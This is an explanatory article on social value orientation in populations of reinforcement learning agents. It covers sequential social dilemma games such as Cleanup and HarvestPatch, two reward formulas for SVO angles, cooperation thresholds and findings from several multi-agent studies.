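# Mixed social value orientations in populations of reinforcement learning agents

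## What are social value orientation and sequential social dilemmas?

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. Machine-learning researchers have applied it to artificial agents by building an orientation into each agent's reward. They train populations in which the orientations differ, so that one agent learns mostly to raise its own score and another mostly to raise its partners' scores. The agents train in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but a group of selfish players does badly.

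Cleanup is one such game. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which five players move around a small grid with an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they pick. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops once pollution passes a certain level, so the orchard goes bare if nobody cleans. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard while the other four keep picking. The cleaner alone loses picking time, but if the apples are split evenly, it gets only a fifth of those its cleaning produces.

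### Learning alone and learning together

Nobody tells the agents any of these rules. They discover them through reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. The return is the total reward over an episode, that is, one complete play of the game. In training, the agent usually maximises a discounted version of it,

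$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. Discounting therefore works against cleaning even before other players enter the picture.

The agents in this literature are neural networks that take in an image of their surroundings and output a policy and an estimate of future return. Training makes actions more probable when they lead to better results than estimated, and less probable when they lead to worse ones.

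A second learner complicates this. If one agent in Cleanup starts cleaning regularly, the orchard becomes a better place for the other four to stay, and what they had learned about the value of going to the river no longer holds. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity, meaning that as one agent improves, the environment changes for the others. The agents described here don't reason about one another's learning, but treat the other agents as part of the environment and adapt as it changes.

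How much trouble this causes depends on how closely the players' rewards align. In a fully cooperative game, all players share one reward, and in a fully competitive game, one player's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Most of what follows is about mixed-motive games.

### From payoff matrices to games played over time

The simplest mixed-motive games have two players and two actions, cooperate and defect. Four payoffs describe them: $R$ for each player when both cooperate, $P$ for each when both defect, $T$ (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when

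$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Mutual cooperation then gives players more than mutual defection, being exploited by a defector, or taking turns exploiting each other. But players still have a reason to defect. If $T > R$, that reason is greed, and if $P > S$, it is fear that the partner will not cooperate.

Three classic games differ in which of these motives they contain. The payoffs below come from the experiments in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023).

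| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | greed and fear | defect in every case |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | greed | the opposite of the partner's action |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | fear | the same as the partner's action |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the partner does. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing their action alone. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $p$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation earns $3p$ on average and defection earns $1 + 4p$, so defection always earns more and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In Chicken, cooperation earns $2 + p$ and defection earns $5p$, so cooperation is better only when the partner defects more than half the time. In Stag Hunt, cooperation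 earns $4p$ and defection earns 2, so cooperation is better only when the partner cooperates more than half the time. Chicken and Stag Hunt each have several equilibria, and the players' difficulty is settling on one, preferably a good one.

With these numbers, Chicken fails one of the conditions above, because $T + S$ is 7 and $2R$ is only 6. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 each per round, while two who always cooperate get 3 each. Chicken is still a mixed-motive game, but always cooperating is not the best strategy for the pair.

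A matrix game also treats cooperation as a single move, but keeping a river clean takes many. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation in real dilemmas extends over time, comes in degrees, and happens while each player can partly see what the other is starting to do. Their sequential social dilemma extends the matrix definition to such cases. The researcher chooses one set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting, has them play in every pairing, and records the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two matrix. If that matrix meets the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

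The definition leaves some discretion, because researchers must decide which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, a two-player game about collecting apples, Leibo and colleagues classed a policy as defecting if the agent frequently fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival from the game. They also showed that the payoff matrix alone is too coarse, because Gathering and a hunting game, Wolfpack, both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the same change in conditions can favour cooperation in one and discourage it in the other.

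### The rules of the four environments

Four environments carry most of the evidence on mixed orientations.

In HarvestPatch, five players collect apples, worth one point each, on a grid of 24 by 26 cells. The apples grow in separate patches. A picked apple grows back at a rate that depends on how many others remain within three cells of it, and if none remain, it never grows back. Whoever takes the last apple in a patch therefore gets one point but destroys the patch. A player benefits from leaving that apple only if everyone else leaves it too. Players can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target and one from the shooter, which they can use for punishment or aggression. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

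In McKee and colleagues' version, Cleanup has the same beam, number of players and episode length as HarvestPatch, with an added cleaning action. Cooperating in Cleanup means actively contributing, whereas in HarvestPatch it means holding back from taking. The version of Cleanup in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from the AI company DeepMind, has seven players, and its beam removes a player from the game for 50 steps without taking any points, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

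The "in the matrix" games turn the classic dilemmas into games played on a map. Players collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game treats each player's inventory as a mixed strategy and gives each player the average payoff of their strategy against the other's. Both start with one resource of each colour. If one then collects two green and the other two red, the first cooperates with weight 3/4 and the second with weight 1/4, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they receive about 1.06 and 3.56 points. Inventories then reset and play continues, so a pair can interact many times in an episode of at least 1,000 steps. Madhushani and colleagues used the two-player form; Melting Pot also has an eight-player form.

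In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game, each act affects the other players immediately, unlike in HarvestPatch and Cleanup. A red mushroom gives one point to the player who eats it. A green one gives 0.4 points to each of the five players, for a total of two. A blue one gives nothing to its eater and 0.75 points to each of the other four. An orange one takes 0.1 points from its eater and may destroy red mushrooms across the map. Eating a green or blue mushroom also freezes the eater for some steps of digestion, so players who benefit others give up time as well as points.

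New mushrooms come from eaten ones, and this is where the dilemma bites. On the figures in Madhushani and colleagues, a red mushroom leaves behind 0.75 new red ones on average, so a group that eats only red runs out of food. A green mushroom leaves 0.75 red and 1.2 green. The best position is to eat red while the others eat green, but if everyone else eats red, somebody selfish should still switch to green. The incentives resemble Chicken. (The two papers disagree on how long digestion takes and how soon each colour spoils, although Madhushani and colleagues report using the Melting Pot environments unmodified.)

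### Orientation in people

In 1978 Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published a theory of interdependence. As McKee and colleagues summarise it, people take the payoffs set by the rules (the "given matrix"), transform them according to how they value different splits between themselves and the other person, and act on the result (the "effective matrix").

Two players can face the same Prisoner's Dilemma, shown in the table, and choose differently because of their social value orientations. A pure altruist values only her partner's payoff. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 0. If her partner defects, the values are 5 and 1, so she cooperates in either case. A competitive player values his own payoff minus his partner's. If his partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 0 to him and defecting is worth 5. If his partner defects, the values are −5 and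 0, so he always defects.

Kelley and Thibaut also saw that two altruists can hinder each other. In a number of matrices, once one person acts for the other's benefit, the other does better to follow the given payoffs than to return the favour. In Chicken, for example, two altruists both cooperate and get 3 each. If an altruist is paired with a selfish player, the selfish player defects and gets 5 while the altruist gets 2. The total rises from 6 to 7, but the split becomes much less equal. McKee and colleagues cite this observation as a parallel to their own findings on uniform populations of altruists.

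Psychologists draw the possible orientations as a ring. The horizontal axis is one's own payoff and the vertical axis is the other person's. An orientation is the direction in which a person would most like to move. An angle of 0° is purely selfish, 45° gives equal weight to both payoffs, 90° is purely altruistic, and negative angles are competitive. Griesinger and Livingston described this geometry in 1973, and Liebrand, later with McClintock, turned it into a test called the Ring Measure. Most of the agent experiments use only angles between 0° and 90°.

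The usual instrument for people today is the slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced. A person makes six choices, each along a line of possible splits. On one of the lines she can keep any amount between 50 and 100, and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The score is

$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\frac{\bar{A}_{o} - 50}{\bar{A}_{s} - 50},$$

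where $\bar{A}_{s}$ is the average amount she gives herself and $\bar{A}_{o}$ the average she gives the other person. Above 57.15° the measure classes her as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and below that as competitive.

These boundaries are odd because the chosen lines do not cover the ring evenly. Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39° on the slider rather than 90°, and a perfect competitor scores −16.26°. Murphy and colleagues calculated the scores of these ideal types and put each boundary halfway between neighbouring scores. The slider's scale therefore does not match the one used in the agent literature, where an agent can have an SVO angle of 75°, which is beyond the score of a perfectly altruistic person on the slider.

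The categories are also less precise than the angle. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) illustrate the measure with a respondent at 22.8°, who values a unit for the other person at 0.42 of a unit for themselves. That respondent is only about a third of a degree above the cutoff for being classed as prosocial. A score near 45° can reflect either a desire for the largest total or a desire for equal shares, and Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to tell these motives apart.

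In their small sample of 56 people at one European university, about 59% were classified as prosocial, about 35% as individualistic and only 3 or 4% as competitive, averaged over three kinds of test. When 46 of them took the slider again a week later, 89% fell into the same category, and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for the Ring Measure. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study of 88 students over a longer interval, also ranked the slider first for reliability but found that it sorts random answers into the categories unevenly. However, slider scores predict behavior fairly weakly, even though they are stable. Among 100 people who took the slider and then played a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239.

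### Training a population

In an agent the orientation is an input. The researcher fixes the angle before training and adds it to the reward by a formula, and the policy is what the agent learns under that reward. A population is uniform if all its agents have the same angle and mixed if the angles differ. (The papers write "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous".)

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, each with its own policy. They ran 100 copies of the game in parallel, which they call arenas. For each episode, they randomly assigned five agents to each arena, let them play for 1,000 steps, and updated the agents' networks from that experience. Thirty agents can form 142,506 different groups of five, so an agent in a mixed population keeps meeting new combinations of generous and less generous partners. An agent in a uniform population also meets new individuals, but they all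 learn under the same preferences.

A mixed population in these experiments can have a narrow range of orientations. For each one, McKee and colleagues drew the 30 angles from a bell curve with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, nearly all the agents lie above 60°, so the population contains stronger and weaker altruists but probably none that are close to selfish.

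Madhushani and colleagues instead had each agent play half of its episodes with other members of its population (population play) and half with copies of itself (self-play). Agents needed some self-play because the later tests can put several copies of one agent into the same game, but self-play alone would have skewed their incentives. The researchers then froze the trained policies and trained one more agent against them, a selfish one with no orientation added to its reward. This best-response agent learns to earn as much as it can from a varied set of partners, and it was the one they tested.

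### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn to deal well only with one another, and Melting Pot is designed to detect this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the players in it. Researchers may train agents on the substrate as much as they like. In the test, these agents, called the focal population, play alongside a background population of ready-made agents they have never encountered. No agent learns during the test, and the score is the average return of the focal players.

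The motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that cannot know whether its cars will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic. The tests cover both cases. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with the habits of the others. In resident mode, they are the majority, which tests whether their own arrangements last when a few unfamiliar agents are present. The original suite had a third mode that fills every place with copies of a single agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as that agent does.

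The background players are designed to be difficult partners. In the "in the matrix" games, they include unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, players that cooperate until the focal player's first or second defection and then never again, and tit-for-tat players, which copy the focal player's last action, some with occasional lapses. One type cooperates for three rounds and then defects. Another starts by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat only after the focal player has retaliated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection is the best reply to the unconditional types but a poor reply to players that retaliate, so no fixed action does well against all of them.

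The protocol draws each focal player independently from the trained population, which matters for mixed populations because, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, it penalises fixed specialisation. A population with a few dedicated cleaners and many pickers may do well in Cleanup when trained together, but a group sampled from it could contain no cleaners or only cleaners. Training a single best-response agent, as Madhushani and colleagues did, avoids that problem, but the test then evaluates only that agent and not the mixed population it learned among.

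A high score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the average leaves out the background players' returns. In one Melting Pot test, three focal agents join four altruists that constantly clean the river and hardly eat, so the focal agents can score well by picking apples and never cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that anyone planning to use such agents in practice record the background players' returns, and how equally these are distributed, as secondary measures.

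## How does a reward weighting change what an agent does?

Researchers have used two formulas to turn an agent's SVO angle into a reward. McKee and colleagues treat the angle as a target for how reward divides between the agent and the rest of its group. Madhushani and colleagues use it to set two weights, one on the agent's own reward and one on the average reward of the others. Two agents labelled 90° can therefore have quite different incentives if they come from different studies.

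### Two formulas for the same angle

Both formulas start from the agent's own reward $r_i$ and the average reward of the other players, $\bar{r}_{-i}$. McKee and colleagues first convert the two numbers into an observed angle,

$$\theta(\vec{R}) = \arctan\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i},$$

and then subtract a penalty for missing the target:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec{R})\bigr|.$$

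In the target-angle reward, $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. McKee and colleagues set $w$ to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup because those values gave the highest collective returns in trial populations of 20 altruistic agents.

The weighted-sum reward of Madhushani and colleagues is simpler:

$$\hat{r}_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta_i.$$

Suppose an agent receives 3 and the others receive 1 on average. The observed angle is then 18.4°, which is 71.6° from the target of an agent aiming for 90°. McKee and colleagues do not state whether the penalty uses degrees or radians, but radians seem more likely because they give the spread of their populations as fractions of π. In radians the gap is 1.25, so with $w = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.25 and the agent's reward falls from 3 to 2.75. Under the weighted sum, an agent at 90° gets $3 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. The table gives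 both rewards at three angles, and how much each changes if the agent's own reward rises from 3 to 4 or the others' average rises from 1 to 2.

| SVO angle | Weighted sum | Target angle | Own +1, weighted sum | Own +1, target angle | Others +1, weighted sum | Others +1, target angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 2.94 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 45° | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
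| 90° | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

At 90°, a weighted-sum agent gains nothing from its own points. A target-angle agent with the same label receives all its own points minus a penalty of at most 0.31 per step at this value of $w$. (If the angle were measured in degrees, the maximum would be 18, which is much more than an apple is worth.) In the example, the target-angle agent values one more point for itself about 18 times as much as one more point for each of the others.

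The formulas also differ at the selfish end. At 0°, a weighted-sum agent is indifferent to what the others get. A target-angle agent at 0° hits its target only when the others get nothing, so it is mildly competitive. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine multi-agent games to run quickly on graphics processors and tested the target-angle reward in all of them. Some of its results fit this reading. In the mushroom game, agents with a target of 0° earned about 6 points, while agents trained on their own reward alone earned 232. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the partner's coin costs the partner two points, they earned 12 and 39 respectively. But in Harvest and Clean Up, the two kinds of agent did about equally badly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the runs come from separate parts of the study and Guo and colleagues treat 0° as ordinary selfishness.

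An angle of 45° can be either a target or a weighting. As a target, it calls for equal shares, which a group can achieve whether everyone earns very little or a great deal. As a weighting, it makes the agent value a point on the others' average as much as a point of its own, however unequal the result. In a two-player game, the agent therefore gives both players equal weight. With five players, the average covers four others, so the agent gives each of them a quarter of the weight it gives itself. Weighting every player equally requires an angle of about 76° with five players and 81° with seven.

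### How small penalties add up

The table makes the target-angle altruist look almost selfish. But the penalty recurs at every step, whereas an apple pays once. McKee and colleagues also smooth the rewards before computing the angle, following an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write the smoothed value as a running sum,

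$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + r_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor and $\lambda$ a further decay. Their reason for using it is that a single reward in a long game indicates little about who is ahead. Most steps in an apple game pay nobody, and an angle computed from one step would jump about or have no value at all.

Smoothing gives an apple a lasting effect on the angle. The agent's own sum and the others' average shrink by the same factor at each step, so their ratio stays the same until somebody earns another reward. For example, an altruist with a target of 90° is exactly on target when its own sum is 0 and the others' average is 1. If it then picks an apple, its own sum becomes 1 and the observed angle falls to 45°. In HarvestPatch, the penalty for this gap is 0.157 points per step, so if nobody earns anything more, the total penalty exceeds the apple's reward after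 seven steps. In Cleanup, where the weight is half as large, this takes thirteen steps. A penalty that looks negligible beside one apple can therefore still change what an agent learns. These figures follow from the formula in radians and ignore discounting.

An agent can close the gap by raising the others' rewards or by holding down its own, but only the first helps anyone. Guo and colleagues report that altruistic agents in their Harvest games may leave so many apples for others that the group's total falls, and in extreme cases may pick none. A weighted-sum agent with an angle between 0° and 90° never gains by discarding its own reward, although at exactly 90° it loses nothing by doing so.

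Madhushani and colleagues do not smooth rewards over time. Smoothing is unnecessary with a weighted sum because the effective rewards over an episode add up to the agent's own return and the others' average return, combined with the same weights, whatever order the rewards arrive in.

Later authors have varied both recipes. Mohamed and colleagues keep the agent's own reward and add a weighted social term to it:

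$$u_i = r_i + \alpha\,(\cos\phi_i\, e_i + \sin\phi_i\, \bar{e}_{-i}).$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and we ignore the smoothing, the agent's own reward gets a weight of $1 + \cos\phi$ and the others' average reward gets a weight of $\sin\phi$. A weighted sum at half the angle has the same ratio of weights, so 90° in this formula corresponds to 45° in Madhushani and colleagues' paper. The angles have to be converted before results from these papers can be compared.

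Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, separate two motives that the target angle combines. One number, $\alpha$, sets how selfish the agent is, and another, $\rho$, sets how much it dislikes inequality:

$$u = \bigl(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, a split of 3 and 1 is worth 2, the same as an equal split of 2 and 2. With $\rho = -1$, the unequal split is worth only 1.5, and as $\rho$ falls further, its value approaches 1, the smaller share. Wei and colleagues applied this formula to expected future returns in Cleanup and Harvest. They concluded that altruism led agents to contribute to the public good, while concern for fairness made their behaviour mutual. The target angle is a single number that sets both altruism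 and concern for fairness, so it cannot separate their effects.

### When concern for a partner changes the best action

The weighted sum makes it easy to calculate how much concern for a partner a game requires. Write $t = \tan\theta$ for the value of a partner's point relative to one's own. Cooperating with a cooperator costs a player $T - R$ and saves the partner $R - S$. Cooperating with a defector costs $P - S$ and gives the partner $T - P$. Cooperation is therefore the better action when

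$$t\,(R-S) > T-R \quad \text{(partner cooperates)}, \qquad t\,(T-P) > P-S \quad \text{(partner defects)}.$$

The right-hand sides are the temptations of greed and fear. The thresholds below are calculated for a single play of each game, from the payoffs in the Melting Pot versions. Madhushani and colleagues did not report them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector is worthwhile once $t$ exceeds 1/4 (about 14°), and cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile once $t$ exceeds 2/3 (about 34°). Defection is therefore best below 14° and cooperation is best above 34°, whatever the partner does. Between those angles, the player does better with the opposite of the partner's action, as in Chicken. At 30°, for instance, defecting against a cooperator yields 4.33 and cooperating yields 4.10, but against a defector, cooperating yields 2.50 and defecting 1.37. Two moderately generous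 players therefore still face a dilemma, because each would prefer the other to be the one who cooperates.

In Chicken, even a selfish player does better by cooperating when its partner defects. When the partner cooperates, a player that also cooperates loses two points and saves the partner only one. It therefore prefers to cooperate only if it values the partner's points at more than twice its own, which requires an orientation above about 63°. Just below that angle, the incentive to defect is very weak. At 60°, a player should still cooperate unless the partner cooperates more than about 98% of the time.

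Stag Hunt keeps both of its equilibria at every angle from 0° up to 90°. A player who hunts stag with a partner who has chosen the safe option loses two points and gives the partner nothing, so no degree of concern justifies it. Concern for the partner does lower the confidence a player needs. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperation pays when

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1+t)}.$$

A player at 0° cooperates when the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 0.5. This threshold falls to about 0.18 for a generous player at 60° and rises to about 0.68 for a mildly competitive player at −15°.

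| Game | −15° | 0° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | always defect | always defect | always cooperate | always cooperate |
| Chicken: cooperate if $p$ is | below 0.23 | below 0.50 | below 0.98 | anything |
| Stag Hunt: cooperate if $p$ is | above 0.68 | above 0.50 | above 0.18 | above 0.11 |

Other papers have found the same pattern with different measures of altruism. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) divides altruism levels in the Prisoner's Dilemma into regions. Mutual defection is an equilibrium when both players' altruism levels fall in one region, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both fall in another. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) analyses the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt using an objective built on the logarithms of payoffs. Cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt without altruism,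 but the other two games each require a minimum amount.

Group size can also change how much weight on others' payoffs cooperation requires, depending on whether the weighting uses a total or an average. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) analyzes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator loses $c$ and gives $b$ to every other player. It finds that the smallest share of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make cooperation stable is $c/(b(n-1)-c)$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, that share is 1 for two players but only 1/7 for five, since a cooperator helps more people. Under the weighted sum, the threshold is $\tan\theta = c/b$, or 27° for the same values, regardless of the number of players, because each cooperator raises the others' average by $b$. If a benefit of fixed total size is spread over more people, as with apples from a clean river,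 the average gain shrinks and the required angle increases.

### What agents trained in the matrix games did

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, in each of the three "in the matrix" games. For comparison, they used the same procedure to train four agents on their own reward alone. Each agent learned from a billion frames of play, and the researchers did three independent training runs with different random seeds. They then recorded what the agents were carrying when they interacted and averaged this over 500 interactions.

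Inventories are a natural measure of what agents do because they are the agents' strategies. A player's payoff changes in proportion to its share of green resources, so in a single encounter one colour is normally better to collect. But every player starts with one green and one red resource, so even a defector who has collected five more red ones still cooperates with a weight of 1/7. Collecting also takes time, so agents interact before they get close to a pure strategy.

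The four selfish agents ended up with similar inventories in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt they learned to defect, and in Chicken they learned some of both. The agents with different angles carried clearly different mixtures, and the higher the angle, the more cooperative the mixture. (The paper's text describes the ratio of red to green as rising with the angle, which would mean more defection. Since the same sentence calls the trend more altruistic, the ratio is almost certainly the wrong way round.)

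The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit the arithmetic closely. The angles −15° and 0° fall below the lower threshold, and 60° and 75° fall above the upper one, so a single-play analysis predicts that agents at the first two angles will defect and agents at the last two will cooperate, whatever their partners do. Madhushani and colleagues found only these two unconditional strategies. In Chicken, they describe a population of mostly cooperative and mostly defecting agents, which is also what one would expect.

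A reward weighting determines less in Stag Hunt, where an agent's best action also depends on what its partners do. The agent's angle sets how many of its partners must cooperate for cooperation to be its best action, and for the 0° agent the threshold is half. Suppose the 60° and 75° agents cooperate and the −15° agent defects. Two-thirds of the 0° agent's partners then cooperate when it plays with the other agents, but it spends half of its episodes with copies of itself. If it currently defects, only a third of its partners overall cooperate, and defecting remains best. If it currently cooperates, five-sixths do, and cooperating remains best. In the trained population, agents cooperated and defected to varying degrees.

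The evidence supports an ordering more than particular thresholds. Madhushani and colleagues published the inventories as bar charts, with error bars from three runs, and gave no numbers in the text. They also trained no agents between 0° and 60°, where both of the Prisoner's Dilemma thresholds lie. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent at 25° would alternate between cooperating and defecting, as the one-shot game suggests, or consistently do one or the other.

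### Mushrooms, and why eating a green one need not be generous

A second experiment extended the design to five players. In Externality Mushrooms, Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°, again with three seeds and a selfish comparison group, and counted the mushrooms of each colour that each agent ate. One can work out what a mushroom is worth to each agent at the moment of eating it, leaving aside digestion and regrowth:

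| SVO angle | Red | Green | Blue | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 0.97 | 0.28 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Red mushrooms are worth the most to an agent with an angle up to about 53°, and blue ones are worth the most above that. Green mushrooms are never worth the most, though they take less time to digest than blue ones. The trained agents broadly followed this pattern. Those with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms, and those with high angles ate more green and blue ones. The selfish agents all ate the colours in similar proportions.

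Agents with low or negative angles also ate some orange mushrooms, which can destroy red ones. This can benefit a competitive agent. At −15°, destroying a red mushroom that another player would have eaten is worth about 0.065 points to the agent. Each has a one-in-four chance of being destroyed, so the agent breaks even if about six such mushrooms are on the map. An agent at 0° gets no comparable benefit from eating an orange mushroom. Some of the orange eating may be poor play.

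Eating green mushrooms is not reliable evidence of altruism. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents in the same game by starting with one player and gradually adding the others. A green mushroom's two points are split equally among all players, so with one or two players, even a selfish agent gets a good reward from eating one. Agents trained this way kept eating green mushrooms when all five players were present, and the group did well. Giving them a stake in one another's rewards then brought no improvement. Selfish agents that started with all five players ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, though each would have gained by switching.

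Eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and other players later eat these, to everyone's benefit. That reward comes many steps after a player eats the first mushroom, so the learning algorithm has trouble connecting the two. Willis and colleagues also found that the group's total reward was highest with one selfish player present, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

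This changes how to interpret the second experiment, although the angles did produce different diets. A high angle rewards the agent immediately for a benefit that a selfish agent would have to wait for, so some of what looks like generosity may come from an easier learning problem. Guo and colleagues found that sharing rewards raised returns in their mushroom game from 232 to 415. They did not increase the number of players gradually, and their orange mushrooms took 0.2 points from every player, so the two findings are compatible.

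### How much concern the longer games require

The one-shot thresholds are of little use for predicting behavior in HarvestPatch or Cleanup, where cooperation takes hundreds of actions. Willis and colleagues estimated thresholds for the Melting Pot versions of these games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each with seven players. Every agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Its reward is then $s\,r_i + (1-s)\,\bar{r}_{-i}$, which is the weighted sum multiplied by a positive constant, with $\tan\theta = (1-s)/s$.

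They first trained agents without sharing, and the resource in Commons Harvest collapsed when there were five or more players. They then lowered $s$ in stages, continuing to train the same agents, to find the largest $s$ at which the group's reward was statistically no worse than the best they measured. This was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. These values correspond to minimum weighted-sum angles between 63° and 67° in Commons Harvest and between 67° and 72° in Clean Up.

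These angles are for changing the behaviour of agents that have already learned to act selfishly. When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had never met another player, slightly less sharing was enough, although learning took longer. Guo and colleagues found that agents in Clean Up did best at a weighting equivalent to 72°, in line with the earlier estimate. On an open Harvest map, however, agents had to weight every player's reward equally, at about 81°, to come within 5% of the best result. Guo and colleagues tested only five levels of sharing and used their own version of the game, and either may explain the disagreement with the earlier estimate.

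At these angles, an agent gives any other player's reward less weight than its own. With seven players, another player's point counts half as much as the agent's own at 72° and about two-fifths as much at 67°.

Target-angle agents also change abruptly in these games, probably for a different reason. Guo and colleagues gave all agents in a group the same target. In Clean Up, the return was about 0 at 22.5°, 51 at 45° and 1,060 at 67.5°. A 45° target requires only equal shares, which a group can have even when its orchard is bare. A higher target requires each agent to earn less than the others' average. They cannot all do this at once, so there is always an incentive to do something for the others. In Coins, the return had already risen to 160 at 45°, because taking the partner's coin immediately creates inequality and a target of equal shares is enough to prevent it.

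Guo and colleagues chose the penalty weight using altruistic agents, whose angle is 90°, and kept it fixed while varying the angle. McKee and colleagues also chose their weight using altruists. Weaker effects at lower angles could therefore be partly due to a weight that suits altruists better.

### What altruistic agents do in the orchard

To see what their agents had learned, McKee and colleagues observed one mixed population from each game for 100 episodes, with five randomly chosen agents playing in each episode. Both populations had a mean SVO angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. For each behaviour, they fitted a regression that accounted for repeated observations of the same agent. The coefficient is the average change in the behaviour associated with a one-unit increase in SVO angle. The unit is probably a degree, judging by the sizes of the results.

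| Game | Behaviour | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | observed reward angle | 1.51 | < 0.001 |
| HarvestPatch | abstention from endangered apples | 0.0065 | 0.006 |
| HarvestPatch | distance from other agents | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Cleanup | observed reward angle | 2.08 | < 0.001 |
| Cleanup | pollution cleaned per episode | 1.68 | 0.001 |
| Cleanup | apples in view when leaving to clean | 0.028 | < 0.001 |

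An endangered apple is the last one in its patch. An agent that eats no endangered apples during an episode gets an abstention score of 1. Each one it eats lowers the score, and eating one early lowers it more because the patch would have had longer to produce apples. Agents at 85° scored about 0.13 higher on average than agents at 65°. One weakness of the measure is that an agent that stands still also scores 1, and the target-angle reward sometimes favours standing still.

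Agents with higher angles also kept farther away from the others, though this is the least certain of the six associations. In HarvestPatch, when several agents share a patch, whoever spares the last apple is likely to lose it to a neighbour. An agent alone in a patch gets the regrowth itself, so it has a selfish reason to leave the apple. Spreading out therefore removes part of the dilemma, and the agents need only agree to keep their distance.

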